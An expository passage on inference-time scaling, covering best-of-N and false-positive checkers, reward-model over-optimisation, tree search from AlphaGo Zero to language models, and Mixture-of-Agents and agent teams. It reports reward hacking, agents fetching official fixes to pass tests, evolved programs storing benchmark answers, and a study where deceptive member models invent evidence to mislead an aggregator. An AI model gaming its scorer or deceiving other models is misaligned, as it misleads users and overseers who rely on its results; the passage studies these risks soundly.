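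A good reward model could in principle recognise a right answer that appears only once. The one in Brown's experiment could not, but later ones have done better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, tested a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME. Voting scored 60% with both 8 and 64 samples, while best-of-N, using a reward model that rates each step of a solution, rose from 70% to 80%. That gain is only three questions out of 30, and on the larger MATH-500 set the same model and reward model fell from 94.8% to 94.0% with best-of-N. So reward models no longer all stop helping at 100 samples or fewer, but whether more samples help depends on the reward model and the questions.

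### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Unit tests accept a bad program if they happen not to touch its fault, and many other checkers err in the same direction. Take a model that gets a question right in 1% of its attempts and a checker that passes every right answer and also 2% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. Another 9,900 are wrong, and 198 of those pass too. The share of accepted answers that are right is

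100 / (100 + 198) = 34%

Drawing a million attempts gives a hundred times as many accepted answers, but still only 34% of them are correct. More sampling raises the chance that at least one answer passes, but doesn't make an answer that passes more likely to be correct.

The same checker works well on easier questions. If half of the attempts are right, 98% of the answers it accepts are right, but this falls to about 5% if only one attempt in a thousand is right. A checker that looks trustworthy on ordinary problems can therefore be nearly useless on very hard ones, where people would most like to use thousands of samples.

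Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that incorrect programs can pass a real benchmark's tests. They had models write short programs for two benchmarks and accepted any program that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then tested the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution turned decimals into whole numbers, which went unnoticed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

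Weaker models produced more of these false positives, which limits the accuracy they can reach by resampling. If 34% of a weak model's accepted answers are right, a stronger model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt will beat it no matter how many times the weak model is sampled. Several models in the study couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Brown's experiment could not have detected such a limit, because it used the same tests to select the answers and to grade them.

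False positives also became more common as the number of attempts rose, because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts. Whatever passes on the 50th attempt comes from a hard task, where wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests (a false positive) lost a chosen number of points, and finding nothing scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best policy for all four models compared was to give up after at most five attempts, even when the score ignored the computation used. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to try. The exact numbers are specific to models from 2024, and when the penalty was low, false positives rose slowly enough for some models to justify many more attempts.

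The ceiling applies to systems that return any answer that passes the test. A system could partly avoid it by comparing the accepted answers and choosing the most common one. If 298 answers to one question pass, and the 100 right ones agree while the 198 wrong ones all differ, a vote picks the right answer. But wrong answers that pass because of the same gap in the test may well resemble each other, and then the vote fails too.

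### When a higher score means a worse answer

With a flawed reward model, as mentioned earlier, extra samples can make the result of best-of-N worse. In another made-up example, 1% of a model's answers are right and get a high score. One answer in 10,000 is worthless but happens to fool the scorer into giving it the highest score of all. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one of those and none of the deceptive ones:

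| Answers sampled | Chance that best-of-N returns a right answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

The coverage formula applies to deceptive answers as well as correct ones. Deceptive answers are rarer, so they take more samples to appear, but once one appears, best-of-N is certain to choose it. The average score keeps rising, so someone who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

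Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward (the score a system selects for) goes with a strictly lower true reward. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured the effect at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and scored the chosen answer with the gold model.

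To compare different values of n, they needed a measure of how hard best-of-n pushes. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it has a simple formula. Rank all the answers a model might give from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands below a point u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so it is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single answer to land at u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

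KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This is exact if no two answers tie. Ties make the shift smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. It comes to 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n is a gentle form of pressure, since each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed the curve

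true quality = d × (α − β × d)

where zero is the quality of an average single answer. The number α describes how much good the selection does at the start, and β how quickly the scorer's errors take over. Quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. To take round numbers, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. Quality is then 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.0 near n = 150 and is back down to 0.66 at n = 60,000. The researchers chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

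Larger proxy models had a smaller β and could withstand more optimisation, and more training data also helped. The size of the model writing the answers had little effect on the amount of over-optimisation, though the study compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies produced a similar rise and fall, so the problem affects training as well as inference.

Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall by itself. If a score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal spread, then half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where the extra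 length adds anything.

In all of these cases, the model occasionally produces a misleading answer, though not through deliberate deception, and the selection step picks it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. This is a reason not to extrapolate from GPT-3-era experiments to the models of 2026. The coding agents described above, which looked up official repairs, were not attacking a scorer, but they did take extra steps to get a passing result.

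### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to sample less. Wang and colleagues turned the coverage formula into a stopping rule. After some initial samples, their software estimates how often an answer will score above a chosen threshold, and it stops once the chance of having drawn at least one such answer reaches a set level, such as 95%. If 5% of answers clear the threshold, that takes 59 samples. On the 2024 AIME, this matched the 80% accuracy of best-of-64 with 46% fewer tokens. The rule was designed to save computation and relies entirely on the scorer, so it reduces exposure to misleading answers only by drawing fewer answers.

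Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, dealt with over-optimisation directly. They first proved a limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N

where C is larger the rarer good answers are in the model's output, and ε is the typical error of the reward model. The first term shrinks with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because more samples reach further into the rare answers, where the scorer is least reliable. They also proved that the growth is real in the worst case and not a weakness of the proof. Somewhere in between lies a best N, but it differs from question to question and a user usually cannot know it.

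Their alternative to best-of-N, called InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly the selection can favour any single answer. The software scores a batch of answers and uses the scores to set a cutoff. Answers below the cutoff get no weight, and answers above it get more weight the higher they score. The software then goes through fresh answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was in a single attempt, whereas InferenceTimePessimism caps the increase at a fixed maximum that does not depend on how many answers the software draws.

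In the example with one deceptive answer in 10,000, a maximum of about 100 would keep the chance of returning a deceptive answer to roughly 1%. Right answers, which make up 1% of attempts, could still become the most likely result. However, the method sometimes returns a mediocre answer when a better one was available.

On GSM8K, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, best-of-N first improved and then got worse as N grew, whereas the new method improved and then leveled off. Huang and colleagues proved that the quality of the new method's answers never drops below a certain floor, however large N is. The floor depends on a setting that the user must choose, ideally from the values of C and ε, which are normally unknown. They also proved that no method that relies only on a flawed scorer can exceed a certain limit. A cap on the search protects against rare answers that fool the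 scorer, but does little against the scorer's mistakes about common answers.

Safety tests of single answers can therefore miss what a best-of-N system will do. If one answer in 10,000 exploits the scorer, a tester who reads 100 ordinary answers has a 1% chance of seeing such an answer. A system that samples 10,000 answers from the same model and picks the top-scoring one will return such an answer to the user 63% of the time. To learn how the system behaves, a developer has to test the model together with its scorer, at the number of samples it will use in practice, and judge the results with something other than that scorer.

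## Tree search: from AlphaGo to language models

Best-of-N completes every answer before scoring any of them, so an attempt that goes wrong in its first line uses as much computation as a good one. Tree search scores unfinished attempts, abandons those that look unpromising and uses the remaining computation on the others. The technique is much older than language models, and its most famous success was in the board game Go.

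### How AlphaGo Zero chose a move

DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the game without human examples. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a prior for each legal move and a value for the position. The prior is the probability that the network would choose that move without looking ahead, and the value is an estimate of how likely the player is to win.

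The program then looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each branch is a move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search made of many short simulations, each with four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score until it reaches a position it has not examined yet.
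2. Expand: it adds the legal moves from that position to the tree as new branches.
3. Evaluate: the network gives the position a value and each new branch a prior.
4. Back up: the program returns to the root along the same path, adds one visit to each branch and includes the new value in each branch's average.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. The paper treats expanding and evaluating as one phase. Earlier programs evaluated a position by playing the game out quickly with partly random moves, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo".

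The selection score is

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + own visits)

where Q is the branch's average value so far, P is its prior and c sets how much the program explores. The total counts visits to all the moves from that position. Suppose c is 1.5 and there are two moves, both with a prior of 0.5. Move A has an average value of 0.6 after 10 visits, and move B has 0.5 after 2. A scores 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the program explores B, although A looks better so far. If B's average stays at 0.5, B gets six more visits before the program returns to A.

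Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by more than 2,000 points. When the network played the move with the highest prior probability, without search, it was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Testing the network without search would therefore have greatly underestimated the system's strength.

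A good evaluator also reduces how much search is needed. AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess, lost none of its 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, even though it examined 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

DeepMind also used search in training. A search of 1,600 simulations usually found a better move than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the result of the search, along with the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and those searches gave it better moves to learn from.

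### What changes with language

Tree search suits Go unusually well because the rules allow at most 362 moves in any position and determine who has won. A language model working on a proof or a plan has neither a comparably short list of options nor rules that determine whether it has succeeded.

Someone first has to decide what counts as a step. A single token is usually too small to judge, while a whole solution leaves no unfinished work to search. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, describe the compromise. Smaller steps let the search change course more often, but they add branches and cost. Some systems treat complete solutions as the points of the tree, and a branch is then a rewrite of one solution into another. (The survey's first author is Jiaqi Wei, not the Jason Wei of the chain-of-thought experiments.)

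The number of possible steps is also far larger than in Go. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty tokens. A search can consider only the few that the model proposes, and several of those may express the same idea in different words.

The value estimate is the hardest part of AlphaGo Zero to replace in tree search for language models. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from millions of games, each with a definite winner. Nobody has a comparable record of how often similar partial proofs lead to success, and it is unclear what would count as success for a partial essay.

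### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 both propose and judge the steps, without extra training. Its best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each step was one equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. For each proposed equation, GPT-4 judged three times whether the remaining numbers could make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The software kept the five best partial solutions and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

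The tree search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. A single chain of thought solved 4%, because about 60% of the chains made the game unwinnable with their first equation. A majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of games, so the tree search beat even a perfect choice among them. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost more, at $0.74 per game compared with $0.47.

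The Game of 24 is close to ideal for tree search because an early mistake makes the puzzle unsolvable and is often easy to recognise. On GSM8K's school mathematics questions, tree search raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%.

In a third test, on small crosswords, the search abandoned any grid where GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles, far more than chains of thought did, but GPT-4's errors as an evaluator held it back. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it misclassified rare words as errors, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without this pruning, the search did worse overall but reached the correct grid in three puzzles that the normal version had failed to solve. A mistaken rejection does more harm in tree search than in best-of-N, because the search also loses every answer it could have built from the rejected branch.

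### Process reward models

GPT-4 judged the steps because a prompt told it to. Developers can instead train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. (An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer.)

Early process reward models were trained on solutions whose individual steps people had labeled right or wrong. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a public dataset of such labels and found that it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N sampling. They suspected that the labels transferred poorly because the solutions came from GPT-4, while the team was using Google's PaLM 2.

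They therefore produced labels automatically. The model finished the problem several times from each step of a solution, and the share of correct final answers became the step's score. If 12 of 16 continuations are correct, for example, the step scores 0.75. Like AlphaGo Zero's value, this score estimates the chance of success from the current position. It measures the step's validity only imperfectly, since the model may correct an error later or reach the right number by luck. The method also needs training questions with known answers, which is one reason process reward models have worked mainly in mathematics.

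### Matching the method to the question

Snell and colleagues used their scorer to compare best-of-N with a score-weighted vote, beam search, and lookahead search on competition mathematics. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, beam search writes 16 first steps, keeps the four with the highest scores, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search writes up to k further steps before it scores a step, which multiplies the computation by k + 1. It is similar to Monte Carlo tree search without the deliberate exploration.

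On small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 answers, the advantage shrank, and beam search often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Some of the solutions the searches selected ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The searches had found texts that the scorer rated too highly, which is the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

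The KL formula from that section helps explain why this happens so early. Suppose software builds a solution in ten steps, each time writing four versions and keeping the one with the highest score. This takes about as much computation as writing four complete answers. Each choice shifts the output by a KL divergence of log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64, so ten choices shift it by 6.4. Best-of-n needs about 1,600 complete answers for an equal shift. Choosing step by step therefore gets much more out of a small amount of computation, but it also starts selecting for the scorer's errors much sooner.

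The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. The researchers sorted questions into five levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, because the model was already likely to be right and further selection mostly amplified the scorer's errors. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because correct solutions were rare and the scores helped guide the model towards them. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

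Choosing the method by difficulty, which the paper calls compute-optimal scaling, came close to the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 answers per question. This fourfold reduction doesn't count the 2,048 answers used to estimate each question's difficulty. Difficulty could also be estimated from the scorer's ratings instead of the true answers, but this took just as many samples. Compute-optimal scaling would save compute in practice only if difficulty could be estimated in advance with much less compute.

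The comparison with a model about 14 times larger, described in the first section, comes from the same experiments. Only the small model searched, so we can't infer which model would do better if both did. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen search method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two mathematics tests. The best method again depended on the difficulty of the problem, and also on the model and the process reward model. These results are for competition problems with short answers and are poor evidence about tasks that require knowledge the small model lacks.

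### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search early in its work on R1, and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a small step and to judge whether it is correct. Training against a learned scorer also risks reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without solving the problem, and DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the scorer.

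When DeepSeek tried tree search, it ran into the problems described above. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning. DeepSeek also could not train a precise enough value model, so it could not reproduce AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which the model and the search improve each other.

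The final R1 instead does a kind of search within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, unlike voting or Monte Carlo tree search. R1 thus learned in training to match its computation to a problem's difficulty, roughly as Snell's team had done with an external procedure, although it still uses too many tokens on some easy questions.

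These were one company's early attempts to use search to train a general reasoner, so they do not show that search is useless to a model that can already reason. But they explain why long chains of thought became the standard method. A chain needs no scorer while the model is writing it, and in training a program only has to check the final answer.

### Where search has held up

Formal proof comes closest to the conditions of Go. In Lean, each step is a command that changes the list of statements still to be proved. Lean rejects invalid commands immediately, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's methods and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a system still has to guess which unfinished proofs are promising. A bad guess wastes time but cannot make Lean accept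 an invalid proof.

In program evolution, every candidate is a complete program that can be run, so the system doesn't need to estimate the value of an unfinished one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from a database, has language models modify them, runs the results and stores the best ones that work correctly. To preserve variety, it may keep several populations apart, or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

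In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects. The compute-intensive language model designs a search that ordinary processors can then run many times, using little compute per run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A program can check such a grid completely, so verifying a new record does not require trusting the model.

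In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which makes the shape of the tree adjustable. At each point, the software can either generate a new answer or refine an existing one. It keeps a probability distribution over the score each option is likely to bring, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. Options with good records are chosen often, but little-tested options still get a chance because their distributions are wide. In effect, the software divides its budget between parallel and serial compute as results come in.

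However, a complicated search may succeed for a simple reason. Scattered Forest Search, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to repair faulty programs, had achieved the best reported results on that task. *Understanding Scattered Forest Search* (Tanaka and Sato, 2026) compared it with two simpler methods, one that repeatedly revises the latest program and one that keeps returning to the initial programs with better repair instructions. Scattered Forest Search behaved more like the second, and Tanaka and Sato suggest that this simpler method may refine programs in much the same way.

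Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best where answers can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. In these areas, researchers routinely report that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model answers once and always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, since tree search uses far more computation. On open-ended writing, the gains are usually marginal. Search can reduce accuracy when the scores guiding it are only weakly related to correctness, and its benefits don't justify the extra computation on easy questions or when checking uses up most of the budget.

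Published gains are also hard to compare, because they often mix the effects of search with those of model size, hardware and the compute used for evaluation. Wei and colleagues therefore want researchers to report compute separately for generating, scoring and verifying text, along with the time taken.

Search can also produce training examples. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a search tree during reinforcement learning and trains the model on solutions from it, which is closer to what AlphaGo Zero did. Training on these solutions may also reduce the repeated work across related questions, which Snell lists as a limit of test-time compute.

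### A record of alternatives, and pressure on the evaluator

A search tree contains information that a single chain may not, including the steps the model proposed, their scores and the branches the software dropped. Yao and colleagues argue that this makes a model's decisions easier to interpret, because the steps are in readable language. The tree could help an overseer a good deal, for example by showing that an agent's options included asking for permission and going ahead without it, and which one scored higher. Developers can also use tree search as a safety filter by making the software cut certain branches, which a later section covers.

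The record reliably shows what the software selected, but it shows less about why. The text of a step may omit some of the computation behind it, and a learned score of 0.7 comes with no explanation. Trees also grow too large for people to read. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game of Go involves 320,000 simulations. Where reasoning models have replaced explicit search, overseers see only the alternatives that the model writes down.

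The greater danger is that search optimises hard for whatever its evaluator rewards. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) argues that AlphaEvolve can keep optimising for a long time without trouble from a model's hallucinations or biases, because it scores programs by running them. This does keep them out of the scoring, but a person still has to write the evaluator, and it can have gaps. If it measures speed on five fixed inputs, the fastest program may be one that has stored the five answers. Such a trick spoils one answer in best-of-N, but in program evolution a high-scoring program that uses it becomes a parent of later programs, so the trick can spread through the population.

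Careful records help to detect this. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which agents evolve programs and run their own experiments, comes with a public archive of run records and audits of access to the evaluation. Outsiders can use these to look for agents that got their scores improperly.

Lean can check mathematical proofs, but nobody has a comparable checker for whether a plan is safe or honest. A developer who wants a search to prefer safe plans has to use a learned score, and the search will then favour plans that the scorer mistakenly rates as safe. Snell's experiments suggest that a search can start to exploit a scorer's errors with modest amounts of compute, and on questions the model already handled well.

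## Combining several models: Mixture-of-Agents and the agent teams of 2026

In the methods described so far, one model writes all the answers, and a vote or a scorer picks among them. Developers can also put the same question to several different models, which may know different things, and have another model write a single answer based on theirs, which researchers call aggregation. Agent teams divide a large job among many agents, which work on separate parts and exchange messages. Both methods let developers spend far more computation on a question than a single chain of thought could use. The result depends on how the members influence each other as well as on how good each one is.

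### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

The best-known design for aggregation is Mixture-of-Agents (MoA). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open models in three layers. (This is not the Wang team that devised the stopping rule for best-of-N.) The system answers a question as follows:

1. Each of the six models, acting as a proposer, answers the question by itself.
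2. Each model receives the question again, along with all six answers, and writes a new answer.
3. A single model, the aggregator, reads the six new answers and writes the final one.

The system writes 13 answers to each question. It needs no extra training, because the models communicate only through prompts. Each model's prompt contains an instruction to combine the answers it receives into a better one, and a warning that some of them may be biased or wrong.

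For example, one user wanted to talk about "Smooth", which the user called a song by Rob Thomas. Llama 3's answer described the song as a collaboration between Thomas and the guitarist Santana, and another model's answer mentioned the song's 12 weeks at number one. The final answer included both facts, whereas best-of-N would have returned only one model's answer. When Wang and colleagues had the aggregator pick one of the proposers' answers instead of writing its own, the results were much worse.

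The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of real use. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each of a system's answers with one from an older version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that the system's answer is better. A score of 50% means the system matches the older GPT-4. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark corrects for length. MoA scored 65.1% using only open models, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM, the best of MoA's member models. A cheaper version with two layers scored 59.3% at about GPT-4o's cost.

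AlpacaEval's rankings agree closely with those of human evaluators, but they measure preference, and people can prefer an answer that contains mistakes. The judge gave Llama's answer about "Smooth" a score of 0.00, although the answer corrected the user's mistake. MoA also makes users wait in conversation, because they see nothing until the last layer starts to write.

### Several models or one good one

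Wang and colleagues thought much of the benefit came from variety among the models. The two-layer version scored 61.3% with six different proposers and 56.7% with six answers from a single model.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion. Its method, Self-MoA, samples the strongest model repeatedly and has an aggregator combine the samples. With six answers from WizardLM and the same aggregator as before, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, against 59.1% for the mixture of six models.

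The two results probably differ because Wang's team sampled a weaker model. Li and colleagues suspected this but could not confirm it, since the earlier paper does not name the model. But that paper's figures for individual proposers strongly suggest it was Qwen1.5-110B, which scored 56.7%, exactly the figure for the single-model test. WizardLM scored 63.8% as a proposer, higher than the mixture of all six.

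Li and colleagues then varied the proposers and the randomness of sampling, and measured how the results depended on quality (the proposers' average accuracy) and diversity (the effective number of different answers among the six). Both helped on all three benchmarks, but quality helped more. Raising quality by one standard deviation went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for diversity. Adding a weaker model to a mixture increases diversity but lowers average quality, and the loss often outweighs the gain.

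Mixing did help slightly when the questions came from three fields and each model was best in one of them. The best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated samples from the best all-round model. This advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues used the best model for each field, which requires knowing the field in advance. After they had combined 30 samples from one model, adding answers from another of similar quality raised accuracy by about two points, while adding answers from a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5. Further samples from the same model sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because they stopped adding anything new.

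### Why independent errors matter

The value of a second opinion depends on whether it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If all three make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

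Real models usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose one question in five misleads all of them, because their training data contain the same misconception, and that on the other questions each model is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but adding voters now has a limit:

| Voters | Independent errors | One question in five misleads all | Identical errors |
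|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 80% | 70% |

The shared misconception hardly matters with three voters, but with 101 it accounts for nearly all the remaining errors. On the misleading questions, all 101 voters agree on the wrong answer, while on the others only about 88 agree on the right one. Anyone who treated a larger majority as stronger evidence would therefore be most confident in the wrong answers.

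A similar limit applies to averages. If N judges give scores whose errors have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand judges is about as reliable as that of five independent ones.

As with repeated samples from one model, voting lowers accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time.

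Copies of one model share all their weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and the same mistaken beliefs. Different models are more independent, but they also learn from much of the same text. This doesn't contradict Self-MoA's good results, because those benchmarks measure average quality, and one strong model can average higher than a varied group. But catching a rare, serious error requires a checker that doesn't share it, so approval of a plan by ten copies of a model provides much less assurance than approval by ten independent reviewers.

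### One deceptive member

Members can also mislead the aggregator. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this on a seven-model MoA with three proposers, a second layer of three, and one aggregator. They instructed some of the models to deceive, so the study shows how much damage a deceptive member can do, but not how often models would deceive without being told to.

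On AlpacaEval, the Llama aggregator scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% with the help of the other six models. Wolf and colleagues then made one powerful model in the second layer argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. With this one deceptive model among the seven, the score fell to 37.9%, slightly below the aggregator's score alone.

The second test used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. Wolf and colleagues gave the truthful models the right answer and asked them to argue for it without stating it. One kind of deceptive model, the promoter, received the same instructions but a wrong answer, and it misled the aggregator without having been told that the answer was wrong. Another kind, the opposer, also argued against the right answer and could make things up.

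The damage depended heavily on the setup. When every model except the aggregator had the full passage, one opposer lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%, while one promoter lowered it only to 96.4%. In the worst case, which used a different aggregator and gave each model only part of the passage, one opposer lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing the opposer there raised accuracy by 45 points, even though its part of the passage was lost too, so missing information did less harm than confident false information.

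The opposers' position also affected accuracy. Three in the first layer reduced it to 23%, even though three truthful models came after them. Three in the second layer reduced it only to 64%, apparently because they had read truthful arguments first and argued less convincingly for the wrong answer.

A larger aggregator resisted deception better on the reading test, but not on AlpacaEval. The most effective defence converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the answers into two groups by similarity, and discarded the smaller group. This raised worst-case accuracy from 44% to 82% and restored the full score on AlpacaEval. Another defence ran the aggregator on every subset of the answers and took a majority vote, but it raised worst-case accuracy only to 61%.

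Both defences assume that most members are honest and give similar answers. A filter that discards outliers will also discard the answer of the only member that detects a problem. If several copies of one model share a fault, the filter may keep their faulty answers and discard the good one.

### How a lead agent divides work

In MoA, every model answers the same question, whereas the members of an agent team usually do different jobs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial example. A lead agent reads the user's request, plans the research and saves the plan, which could otherwise be lost when the agent's context window fills up. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, a format for its findings, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search in parallel and report back, and the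 lead agent decides whether to assign more work. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

Dividing the work helps most when a job has many separate parts. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The team found the answers by splitting up the job. Overall, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test.

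Much of this gain may come from extra computation. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they make it possible to use enough tokens. Each subagent has its own context window, so the team can take in more text than would fit in one.

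Dividing the work badly wastes much of that computation. Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent's only instruction was to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to add rules to the lead agent's prompt for how many subagents to use for each kind of question.

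Anthropic thought at the time that most coding was a poor fit for teams, because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately. Teams have since done better at it. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents working on shared code wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000.

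### When a team beats one agent

To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the single agent a comparable budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did so in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They matched the total number of steps, so a member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

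- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
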